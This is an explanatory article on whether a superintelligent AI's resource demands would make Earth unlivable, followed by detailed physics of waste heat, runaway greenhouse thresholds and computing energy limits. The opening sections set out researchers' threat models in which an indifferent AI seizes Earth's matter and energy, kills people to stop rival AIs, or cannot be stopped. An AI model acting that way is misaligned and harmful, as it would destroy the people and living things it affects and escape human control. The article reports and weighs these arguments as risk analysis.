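# How much a capable AI's plans would change Earth's temperature, air and surface

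## The claim that an advanced AI would make Earth unlivable

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence argue that a sufficiently capable AI would end life on Earth as a side effect of its other plans. They have in mind a superintelligence, a system that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field and can act on the world through factories, power plants and machines. Almost any large goal would give such a system a use for more energy and raw material, and Earth holds both. Living things depend on the same land, air and sunlight that the machines could use, and an AI that placed no value on life would have no reason to leave any for them.

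The best-known proponents of this claim are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025. On the book's website, under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that a rush to smarter-than-human AI would most likely produce an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end" and wipes out humanity in the process. Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022), an essay for general readers, argues that if the arguments for human extinction hold, they also hold for the whole biosphere, and that the danger is fundamentally environmental.

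### The line about atoms

In the most quoted sentence in this debate, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but that your body is "made out of atoms" it could put to another use. The sentence comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which circulated as a draft dated 31 August 2006. Yudkowsky's page for the chapter places it in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). The sentence concerns an AI that already has molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky argues that such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the Solar System to suit its goal, and that people would survive only if the goal took account of them.

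The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made much the same argument seven years earlier, in a mailing-list email titled *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999). Another correspondent had doubted that a vastly superior mind would care about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom saw no reason why it wouldn't, and answered that if the AI is better off with these atoms, "however slightly", then everyone could be dead. His argument therefore applies even if the AI would gain very little from using Earth.

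Yudkowsky later put the argument in economic terms, in a challenge that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted and answered point by point (Caplan 2016). Yudkowsky's example is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only aim is to make paperclips. It isn't hostile to people, but leaving them alive has an opportunity cost, because it gives up the paperclips it could make from the same material. This version of the argument applies to farmland, oxygen and the sunlight that falls on a forest as well as to the atoms in human bodies, since all of them have other uses.

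### Why many goals would call for the same resources

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) supplied the general theory. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, improving technology and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final ones. Given mature technology, an agent can turn matter and energy into extra computers, backup copies of itself or defences, and Bostrom thinks such projects could easily use far more matter and energy than one planet contains.

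An AI with a modest goal could still use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, and it would keep checking as long as this didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. An agent that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather material from elsewhere to build defences or compute better ways of running the planet.

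Bostrom also limits the thesis in ways that popular versions often omit. An agent may not find it worthwhile to collect resources if it has no easy way to do so, or if rivals have already taken those within reach. He stresses that the thesis can be used to predict an agent's intermediate goals but leaves open which actions it would take. One can therefore accept that a superintelligence would want a great deal of energy without knowing where it would get that energy or what would happen to Earth's climate.

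Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the book's website, under *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, that even an AI with purely digital interests would need matter and energy to build more computers, cool overheating processors and launch probes to collect more of both. They compare this to mining. Humans evolved on the surface, with no inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres down, but they dig enormous pits because they want metal.

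Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into *n* regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and actions can consume resources or yield new ones, which the agent may then spend anywhere. Its utility, the score it tries to make as high as possible, is a sum over the final states of the regions:

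U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region *i* when Uᵢ is constant, because what happens there doesn't directly change its total score. Suppose that region is Earth, and the agent has what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch" there. This is a course of action that returns whatever resources it uses, yields a new resource at some point, and draws only on resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle. Their example is solar panels that return the energy spent on making them. They prove that if a plan takes nothing from Earth, adding the cheap lunch never lowers the score. It raises the score whenever the agent's best plan for the other regions includes a step that it could not take without the extra resources.

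The proof is easy, as the paper acknowledges, and it shows that an AI's indifference would not protect Earth. But the result holds only if the machines used on Earth would otherwise be "idle". While factories and robots are still scarce, this condition fails, because a machine working on Earth could be working somewhere else. The result therefore does not show where a young and growing machine economy would build first.

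### Soares's 2023 post

The fullest short statement of the claim is a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, in which Soares (2023) asks only why an AI that was truly indifferent to humans and all other sentient life would destroy them. He begins with the line about atoms, then turns to energy. He argues that living matter is fuel, and that an AI that burned the biosphere could think faster or send out its space probes sooner. Because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, an earlier start would let the AI reach more of them. Soares suggests that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he is recalling a calculation he did years ago.

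He then considers the objection that Earth has very little energy compared with the rest of the universe. He answers that the Sun is part of that larger supply, and if an AI enclosed it to capture its light, Earth would freeze even if the AI left the biosphere alone. He also argues that an indifferent agent does not have to choose between the Sun and the biosphere, since it can "harvest both", so the relevant comparison is between the energy the biosphere holds and the energy needed to collect it.

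Soares also argues that an AI might kill people to stop them from building a second superintelligence that could compete with it. He thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than watching them forever. An AI could act on this motive and leave the temperature, the air and the forests much as they were. Arguments about whether AI would kill everyone often mix this motive with the demand for resources, but only the demand for resources involves waste heat or sunlight.

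Soares believes an AI would be indifferent to people, and he thinks that getting it to care even slightly about them is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good values. He says in the post that he leaves the argument for indifference to other writing. When commenters pressed him, he repeated that the point about resources does not establish the conclusion without the premise of indifference.

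### Seven routes to an unlivable planet

The claim that Earth becomes unlivable covers several physical processes, and writers tend to run them together.

The first is waste heat. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a large enough industry on the ground would warm the whole planet. In the closing story of the 2025 book, a superintelligence boils the oceans by using them as coolant. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that choice in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* and refer readers to a 2000 paper by Robert Freitas, who coined the word "ecophagy" for the consumption of a planet's ecosystems by self-replicating machines. They call the technologies in the story speculative, but are more confident that a superintelligence would work close to the physical limits, whatever those turn out to be.

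Machines could also cover farmland and forests with solar farms, mines, factories and computer halls, and people could starve without any change in the climate. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an AI told to cure cancer that keeps building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Soares opens with a different route, burning living matter as fuel, which uses the organisms themselves rather than the land under them.

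A fourth possibility is that an AI might alter the atmosphere on purpose or ruin it through neglect, since machines do not breathe, and oxygen and moisture corrode metal. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023) raises a broader worry in its abstract, that clean air, water and a stable climate might interfere with an AI's best functioning.

An AI might also have a reason to want a colder planet, since cold computers can in principle do more with each joule, but a computer can be kept cold without cooling the planet around it. Erasing a bit of information must turn a minimum amount of energy into heat, and this minimum, called the Landauer limit, falls in proportion to temperature. The book's ending also features quantum computers, and one design for these needs superconductors at extremely low temperatures.

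If an AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of orbiting collectors that capture most of a star's light, Earth would also turn cold as a side effect. The last and most extreme way an AI could make Earth unlivable is to take the planet apart for its material. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated about a similar scenario well before the current debate. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares report it, his example was an AI that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and consumes Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof.

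Some of these routes work against each other. Waste heat would warm the planet, while blocking the Sun would cool it, and an AI that valued cold computers would have a reason to avoid overheating the ground beneath them. The routes also belong to different stages of growth. Heat and land use would begin to matter while industry was still confined to Earth's surface, but enclosing the Sun would require industry spread across the Solar System. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who answered Soares in the comments, considers climate damage from the by-products of rapid industrialisation both much more important and more plausible than a sphere around the Sun.

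### Three yardsticks

The watt is a unit of power, the rate of energy use. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, and a petawatt (PW) is a thousand terawatts.

| Quantity | Watts | In other units | Compared with humanity's use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's power use | about 2 × 10¹³ | 20 TW | 1 |
| Absorbed sunlight: what Earth takes in after reflection | about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 120,000 TW, or 120 PW | 6,000 times |
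| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 380 trillion TW | 19 trillion times |

An industry the size of today's would have to double between twelve and thirteen times to use as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and about 32 more times to match the Sun's total output. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, according to Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). That comes to about 170 PW, of which clouds, ice and the ground reflect roughly three tenths back into space.

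### Replies and conditions

Critics make two main replies. One is that energy and matter are easier to collect in space, so a growing machine economy would build there. The other is that keeping Earth livable would take so little of a superintelligence's resources, perhaps a billionth or less, that it would do so even if it had only a faint preference for it.

The physicist Frank Tipler gave an early form of the space reply in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), where he observed that AIs, unlike humans, are suited to living off Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite him for the view that resources are abundant enough for powerful agents to leave people alone. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that most resources are ultimately in space and that AI systems would want to go there, but that they would also have a motive to take what others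 already hold, by trade, theft or murder. Yudkowsky argues in his 2024 essay that a large Solar System gives an AI no reason to leave a gap in its solar collectors for Earth, just as a billionaire does not give a stranger $77 merely because he would never miss it.

Yudkowsky's comparison counts against the argument that space is *big*. It does not address whether space is *cheap*, which depends on the resources needed for each extra unit of power in each place and so affects where construction happens first. It also does not refute Christiano, whose reply assumes that the AI cares a little about people. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted people alive could easily keep them alive.

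Both sides assume a hypothetical AI that can engineer on the scale of a planet, has plans that call for doing so, and cannot be stopped. Yudkowsky openly makes the second assumption, that some superintelligence "goes hard enough to eat all the sunlight" when it could have stopped at a few gigawatts. His main defense is that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered no one, its developer would count it a failure and build another. A Lawfare review of the 2025 book lists other open questions, including how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a hostile one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Whatever the answers, a given number of terawatts warms the planet by the same amount whether a rogue AI or a human government is running the machines.

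## How waste heat would warm the planet

Almost everything machines do produces waste heat. A motor works against friction, a processor warms its chip, and a lamp's light warms whatever absorbs it. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, estimate that the planet absorbs 99.9% of the photons an LED emits. Only a tiny share of the energy machines use does not become heat, such as the energy stored by lifting stone into a tall building.

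Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it to space as infrared light. Air and water move heat around the planet, but they can't carry it into the vacuum of space. A warmer surface radiates more, so if machines add heat, the temperature rises until the outgoing radiation again equals the energy coming in.

### The energy balance

Let S be absorbed sunlight, W the waste heat from machines, and T the average surface temperature in kelvin. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Once the planet has settled down,

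S + W = ε σ T⁴ A

where σ is a constant of nature, A is Earth's surface area, and ε is the effective share of the surface's radiation that reaches space. Greenhouse gases hold ε to about 0.6. Before there were any machines, S = ε σ T₀⁴ A, with T₀ about 288 K (15 °C). Dividing the first equation by the second removes σ, A and ε:

(T / T₀)⁴ = 1 + W / S

and so the warming is

ΔT = T₀ [(1 + W / S)^(1/4) − 1]

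Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a formula of this kind to estimate how long a planet can host a growing industrial civilisation. For small amounts of heat, the formula gives about 0.6 K of warming per petawatt, so humanity's 20 TW warms Earth by about a hundredth of a degree.

Balbi and Lingam expect ecosystems to collapse at 6 K of warming. At 42 K of warming, the surface averages 330 K and the planet enters a moist greenhouse, in which water vapour rises high enough for sunlight to split it and the hydrogen escapes to space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) adds a third threshold, the "Kelvin Limit", at which the surface reaches the boiling point of water. The table shows the formula's results for each threshold. Its last column assumes that energy use starts at 20 TW and grows by 1% a year.

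| Surface average | Warming | Waste heat needed | Times present use | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 294 K (21 °C) | 6 K | 10 PW | 500 | 630 |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 42 K | 87 PW | 4,300 | 840 |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 85 K | 220 PW | 11,000 | 930 |

Better engineering doesn't change these figures. A more efficient computer does more work with each watt, but each watt still warms the planet just as much.

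### Why the real thresholds are lower

The formula holds the greenhouse effect and the planet's reflectivity fixed, but warming would change both. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Climate scientists estimate that a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, would eventually warm the surface by about 3 K. The formula gives only 1.2 K for the same heating. If waste heat sets off the same feedbacks, 6 K of warming would take about 4 PW, or 200 times present use.

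At higher temperatures the correction gets much larger, because there is a limit to how much heat a wet planet can radiate. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains that as water vapour builds up, the lower air becomes opaque to infrared light, and radiation escapes to space only from a layer high in the atmosphere. The temperature of that layer stops depending on the temperature of the ground, so the planet radiates no more heat even if the surface keeps warming.

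If the planet takes in more than this limit, it keeps warming until the surface reaches about 1,400 K and glows at wavelengths that water vapour lets through. By then the whole ocean has evaporated. Earth now absorbs and emits about 239 W/m². Goldblatt and Watson cite calculations of the limit at 290 and 310 W/m², and a later calculation puts it at 282. Over the whole planet, the gap between 239 and these limits equals 22 to 36 PW of added heat.

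A runaway greenhouse may take even less added energy than that. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) describes a three-dimensional climate model in which the climate was no longer stable once average incoming sunlight, before any reflection, rose above about 375 W/m². Today's average is 341 W/m². The added 34 W/m² would deliver 17 PW if Earth absorbed all of it, and 12 PW if Earth reflected three tenths, as it does now. So a runaway could start at between 600 and 900 times present power use, where the simple formula predicts only 7 to 10 K of warming. The runaway takes less added energy in the model than the gap between 239 and 282 W/m² suggests because, as the planet warms, it loses ice, its air holds more vapour, and it absorbs more of the sunlight it already receives.

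The 12 PW trigger is only approximate. Leconte and colleagues found that dry air over the subtropics lets extra heat escape, which raised their threshold above those from one-dimensional models, while clouds had the opposite effect. They also simulated stronger sunlight, which falls by day and mostly on the tropics, whereas machines would give off heat around the clock wherever they were.

The same simulations cast doubt on Balbi and Lingam's second threshold. The upper atmosphere stayed so cold and dry that little water escaped, so a planet at 330 K might keep its oceans for a very long time. But its average surface temperature of 57 °C would be far above what crops, forests or unprotected humans can stand.

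Waste heat could also cause a full runaway. Goldblatt and Watson conclude that adding carbon dioxide is unlikely to do so, even in principle, though they don't rule it out. Carbon dioxide makes it harder for heat to leave but adds no energy. Nuclear power plants do add energy, and enough of them would push the total over the limit.

Internal heat may already have warmed some planets around other stars, much as waste heat would warm Earth. When a planet follows a stretched orbit close to its star, changing gravity flexes its rock and heats it from inside. In *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, Kane and Miles (2026) add this heat to absorbed starlight and set a limit of 295 W/m² for the total. They cite an earlier estimate that 1 to 10 PW of such heating could dry out an Earth-mass planet over about 100 million years, if it were already at the hot edge of the range where liquid water can exist. For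 some planets on their list, including TOI-912 b, the calculated internal heat is larger than the starlight, although astronomers have yet to confirm several of the orbits.

### Why the source of the energy matters

The amount of heat that a watt of electricity adds to the planet varies widely with its source. Coal, uranium and fusion fuel release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A typical nuclear plant adds about three watts of heat for every watt of electricity, counting both the heat lost at the plant and the heat from the machines it powers. Satellites would also add heat if they collected sunlight that would have missed Earth and beamed the power down.

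Wind and hydroelectric plants add almost nothing, because moving air and falling water were going to turn into heat anyway. Solar panels on the ground are in between. Sunlight that the ground would have absorbed ends up as heat with or without a panel. The panel adds only the light that the ground used to reflect and the panel doesn't:

added heat per watt of electricity = (reflectivity of the ground − reflectivity of the panel) / efficiency of the panel

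Solar panels add heat when they absorb sunlight that the surface beneath them would have reflected. For each watt of electricity, a panel that reflects 5% of the light and turns 25% into electricity adds 0.6 watts of heat on grassland that reflects 20%, 1.2 watts on pale sand that reflects 35%, and almost none over dark open water. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because both redirect heat flows that already exist. This is true of wind, but it is true of solar only where the panels cover a surface about as dark as they are.

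Ground panels, unlike reactors, also have a limit on how much heat they can add. Earth reflects about 50 PW of sunlight, but roughly three quarters of that is reflected by clouds and air, and only about 12 PW by the ground and sea. Even perfectly black panels over the entire surface could add no more than those 12 PW, or 7 K of warming by the simple formula. An industry that reached 87 or 220 PW of waste heat would therefore have to run on fuel or on power from space.

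### A century or a millennium of growth

Balbi and Lingam conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable in less than about 1,000 years, whether its energy comes from its star or from fuels on the planet. The choice of threshold hardly matters. As the table shows, boiling takes more than twenty times as much power as the first threshold, but energy use growing at 1% a year would increase by that much in about three centuries.

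The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned around 1970, before most of the debate about greenhouse gases, that growing energy use would heat the planet. In the same decade, the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner treated waste heat as a limit on civilisations. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson pointed out in 2008 that waste heat would remain a problem even if greenhouse pollution ended. If energy use grows by 2% a year, the formula gives 3 K of warming after about eight doublings, or 280 years. The physicist Tom Murphy has used 2.3% growth, which multiplies energy use by ten every century and would bring the surface to the boiling point of water in about four centuries.

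Murphy presents this as a proof that such growth must stop, and the historical record may support him. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) argues that the statistical record contradicts steady growth of even 1% a year. It also describes ten scenarios for Earth's next thousand years, developed by Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues, and energy use keeps growing in only four of them. These are objections to a forecast about human societies, and they don't change how much warming a given rate of energy use would cause. A machine economy that built its own factories would not have to follow the human record.

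Flanner and colleagues added waste heat to a full climate model. They spread each country's use of coal, oil, gas and nuclear energy according to where people live, and released it as heat into the model's lowest layer of air. Waste heat averaged 0.028 W/m² worldwide in 2005. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a data page from the US atmospheric research consortium, puts this at about 1% of the effect of human greenhouse gases. The averages were much higher where people burn the most fuel: 0.39 W/m² over the continental United States, 0.68 over western Europe and 4.2 over the Netherlands.

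The model showed no significant continental-scale warming from the heat released in 2005 or projected for 2040. For 2100, the researchers projected 0.19 W/m², or nearly 100 TW, which warmed the affected continents by 0.4 to 0.9 °C in the model. The energy-balance formula gives a global average of only 0.06 K for the same power. Feedbacks explain part of the difference, and most of the rest comes from releasing the heat over land, close to where people live.

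These figures also help to judge some recent warnings about AI. The planet could radiate at least 43 W/m² more before it reached the runaway limit, and all of today's waste heat comes to 0.04 W/m², so Zhu and Zhu are wrong to write that Earth's heat outlet is "already performing near maximum capacity". *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) projects that accumulating heat will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, even if Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between what the planet absorbs and what it emits, stays constant. Greenhouse gases cause nearly all of that imbalance, which is a little over 1 W/m², so the projection mostly reflects ordinary global warming. For waste heat alone to reach the simple formula's 6 K threshold in that time, world energy use would have to double about every nine months, starting now.

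### Boiling the oceans, literally

The ocean contains about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water, with an average temperature of roughly 4 °C. Warming all of it to 100 °C takes about 0.5 × 10²⁷ joules, and turning it into vapour takes another 3.1 × 10²⁷ joules. The total, 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, is about as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in 1,000 years.

Most of the ocean would never boil. Goldblatt and Watson point out that vapour adds to the weight of the atmosphere, and higher pressure raises the boiling point. By the time the surface reached 100 °C, the air pressure would have doubled. The sea would keep evaporating from the top, and some liquid would remain until 647 K (374 °C), above which water has no separate liquid state.

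Only heat that the planet fails to radiate away can permanently evaporate the ocean. If machines released 220 PW and Earth still absorbed 120 PW of sunlight, the planet would take in 340 PW. In a runaway greenhouse it radiates at most about 144 PW, so about 196 PW would remain, and evaporating the ocean would take nearly 600 years. To evaporate it in one year, machines would have to release more than 100,000 PW, almost six million times what humanity uses now. Full evaporation also takes far too long to model, so the simulations in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (2023) stop it after a set amount of water.

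Few fuels could supply this much heat. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) lists 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ kg of carbon in the world's coal. Burning all of it would yield less than a five-thousandth of the energy needed. Fusion could supply enough, because seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. If machines could fuse all of it, they would release several thousand times the energy needed to evaporate the seawater.

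Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas for their scenario of boiling oceans, but his paper describes much less warming. He argues that waste heat limits how fast self-replicating machines could consume living matter without being noticed. Machines that released about 100 million joules per kilogram of living matter and took 20 months to consume the biosphere would warm Earth by about 4 °C. Faster machines would warm it more. But Freitas puts the mass of all life at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, so at any speed they would release about 5 × 10²³ joules in total, roughly 1/7,000 of the energy needed to evaporate the ocean. To boil the oceans, the machines would need a separate and far larger power supply, and would have to run it long after the biosphere was gone.

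The time it would take to boil away the oceans is a poor guide to when people would be in danger. A few petawatts of waste heat could cause ecological collapse once feedbacks are included, and 12 to 17 PW might start a runaway greenhouse effect. Surface life would die out centuries before the oceans were gone, unless the machines released far more power than Earth receives from the Sun.

### How the ocean delays the warming

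All the temperatures so far are final ones, for a planet that has had time to adjust. Water stores a lot of heat, so a fast-growing industry could pass a threshold on paper well before the surface got that hot. A second equation describes the delay:

C × (rate of warming) = W − λ ΔT

C is the energy needed to warm the fast-responding part of the ocean by one degree, and λ is the extra power that Earth radiates for each degree of warming. For the top 100 metres of the ocean, C is about 1.5 × 10²³ joules per kelvin. Without feedbacks, λ is about 1.7 PW per kelvin.

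If machine power doubled every year until it reached 10 PW, the machines would by then have given off about 4.5 × 10²³ joules, most of it in the last two years. That would warm the upper ocean by 3 K if none of the heat escaped. Some would escape, so the actual warming would be about 2 K, a third of the 6 K that 10 PW would eventually cause. If power then stayed at 10 PW, the surface would warm by most of the remaining roughly 4 K within a decade or so, but the deep ocean would take centuries to finish warming.

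If growth continued, the delay would add very little time. The upper ocean has warmed by 6 K by the time machine power is near 30 PW, and an industry that doubles every year grows from 10 to 30 PW in about a year and a half. With growth of 1% a year, the upper ocean warms almost exactly in step with the heat released, so Balbi and Lingam's estimate does not need this correction.

The delay is shorter on land. Soil and rock take up heat slowly, so the air above them warms before the sea does, especially if the machines are on land. Ten petawatts released entirely on land would average 67 W/m². Flanner and colleagues find significant local warming where waste heat exceeds 3 W/m². Winds would carry much of the heat out to sea, but the continents could still become dangerously hot for people before the average ocean temperature rose much.

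### Sixteen kilograms of nanomachines

According to one estimate that circulates online, 16 kg of active nanomachines per person would give off enough heat to melt the polar ice caps. At 10 kilowatts per kilogram and with ten billion people, the total is 1.6 petawatts, or 80 times present power use.

Freitas (1999) made a similar calculation in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, assuming the same population and a similar power density. He reported that climatologists had speculated that about 2 PW "might" melt the ice caps. He set a safe maximum of 1 PW for the planet and arrived at about 10 kg of working nanorobots per person. The claim about ice was a passing remark and was not based on a model of the ice sheets.

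Spread over the globe, 1.6 PW is about 3 W/m², slightly less than the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The energy-balance formula gives 1 K of warming, and ordinary feedbacks raise that to perhaps 2.5 K. If that warming lasted thousands of years, it could well remove most of Greenland's ice, but much of Antarctica's would probably survive. Nearly all of the heat would escape to space. If all of it went into the ice instead, it could melt both ice sheets, which would take about 9 × 10²⁴ joules, in some 180 years.

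So the estimate is right about the power but greatly overstates how fast and complete the melting would be. By the same arithmetic, heating the surface to 100 °C without feedbacks would take about two tonnes of nanomachines per person. If a runaway can start at 12 to 17 PW, as the simulations of stronger sunlight suggest, 120 to 170 kg per person would be enough to start one.

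## How much energy and cold computing needs

Dangerous warming takes thousands of terawatts, and today's computers use a small fraction of one. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 for 2030. The 2025 figure is an average of 55 gigawatts. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) puts world consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used 1.7% of the world's electricity. Their 55 gigawatts was about 0.3% of all the power humanity uses and one part in two million of the sunlight Earth absorbs. It warms the planet by a few hundred-thousandths of a degree.

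Data centres' electricity consumption grew by 17% in 2025. At that pace it would reach 10 PW, the simple formula's threshold for ecological collapse, in about 77 years. At 50% a year, the rate at which AI-focused centres grew, it would take about 30 years.

Many data centres also evaporate water to carry heat away. Each litre absorbs about 0.7 kilowatt-hours as it evaporates, so even removing all the heat that data centres gave off in 2025 this way would have used about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water, compared with the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw each year. Power stations use more water to supply the electricity, and a large site can strain the supply of a dry town, but the global amounts are small. The vapour releases its heat again when it condenses, so evaporation doesn't cool the planet.

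### The least heat a computation can make

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out how little heat a computer could give off when it erases a bit. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The memory has gone from two possible states to one, so its entropy, a measure of disorder, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T, this takes an amount of heat

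E = k T ln 2

At room temperature the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physics Today's *Nanoscale magnet tests the Landauer limit* (2016) reports that one team reached it in a laboratory system in 2012, and Jeffrey Bokor's group at Berkeley later showed the principle also holds for tiny magnets like those that store data.

Current AI hardware uses far more energy than the minimum needed to erase bits. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin processors as performing 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second on four-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or 25 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The comparison is a little unfair, since one operation erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a four-bit multiplication switches at least 30 transistors. If each switch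 counts as one erasure, the site uses about 800,000 times the minimum.

Ordinary chips can close only part of this gap. A transistor needs an energy barrier perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer amount, or random thermal motion would flip its bits. Each switch also charges a stretch of wire, and the charge needed per volt for each millimetre of wire (its capacitance) has barely changed as chips have shrunk. Ho and colleagues assigned ranges to these quantities, ran many random combinations, and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a typical error of about a factor of five either way. That is about 200 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, the chip they used for comparison, and about 340 times that of the Rubin site as a whole.

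AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, a 340-fold improvement would take about 17 years. Smaller transistors won't deliver all of that. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021, whereas five years of 40% annual gains would make it more than five times as efficient.

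### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An ordinary adder does this routinely. When it outputs 4, the output doesn't show whether the inputs were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. Landauer considered a machine that kept a record of every step, but the records would soon have filled its memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes the solution his colleague Charles Bennett found in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which clears the records without destroying information. In its simplest form, this method doubles the running time.

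A reversible program saves little on an ordinary chip, because the circuits waste energy in another way. To write a 1, a chip connects a wire abruptly to its power supply, and about as much energy turns into heat as ends up stored in the wire. Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually and later draw the stored energy back. If the wire has capacitance C and resistance R, and the voltage V rises over a time t much longer than RC, the heat is about

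(RC / t) × C V²

instead of ½ C V². Doubling the time halves the heat per operation. A chip at half speed also does half as many operations each second, so its power falls to a quarter. Two such chips then do the work of one fast chip for half the power, as Hannah Earley, who co-founded the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, explained to FirstPrinciples.

Even a reversible computer has to use some energy, because it must erase bits when it corrects errors or prepares blank memory (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017, *That is not dead which can eternal lie*).

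About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, but none has scaled up to a commercial product, according to DeBenedictis (2026) in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*. He thinks the main reason is that ordinary metal inductors, which take energy back from the circuit and return it on the next cycle, lose too much of it. Superconducting inductors would lose far less. He calculates that a single layer of them could serve a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but a high-end AI processor would need hundreds of layers.

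Vaire tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. In the same article, DeBenedictis says Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. Ice River's circuits were deliberately simple, mostly adders and shift registers. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, Earley said the next chip would aim for competitive performance. Designers also need better software. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a tool that converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one and compares the energy recovered with the overhead from extra wires, leftover outputs and backward steps.

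A 30% saving is about what conventional AI hardware gains in a year. Reversible computing matters much more for an AI that has reached the limits of ordinary chips than for anyone building a data centre now.

### What a terawatt would buy

The table shows how many four-bit operations per second could run on 1 TW and 10 PW. The last row assumes 30 erasures per operation at room temperature.

| Efficiency | Operations per joule | With 1 TW | With 10 PW |
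|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin site today | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| Estimated limit of ordinary chips | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10³¹ |
| Landauer limit | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10³¹ | 1.2 × 10³⁵ |

One terawatt is about 18 times what all data centres use now. The Rubin site needs 2.5 kilowatts per processor. At that rate, one terawatt would run 400 million processors, and ten petawatts would run four trillion, or about 500 for every person alive.

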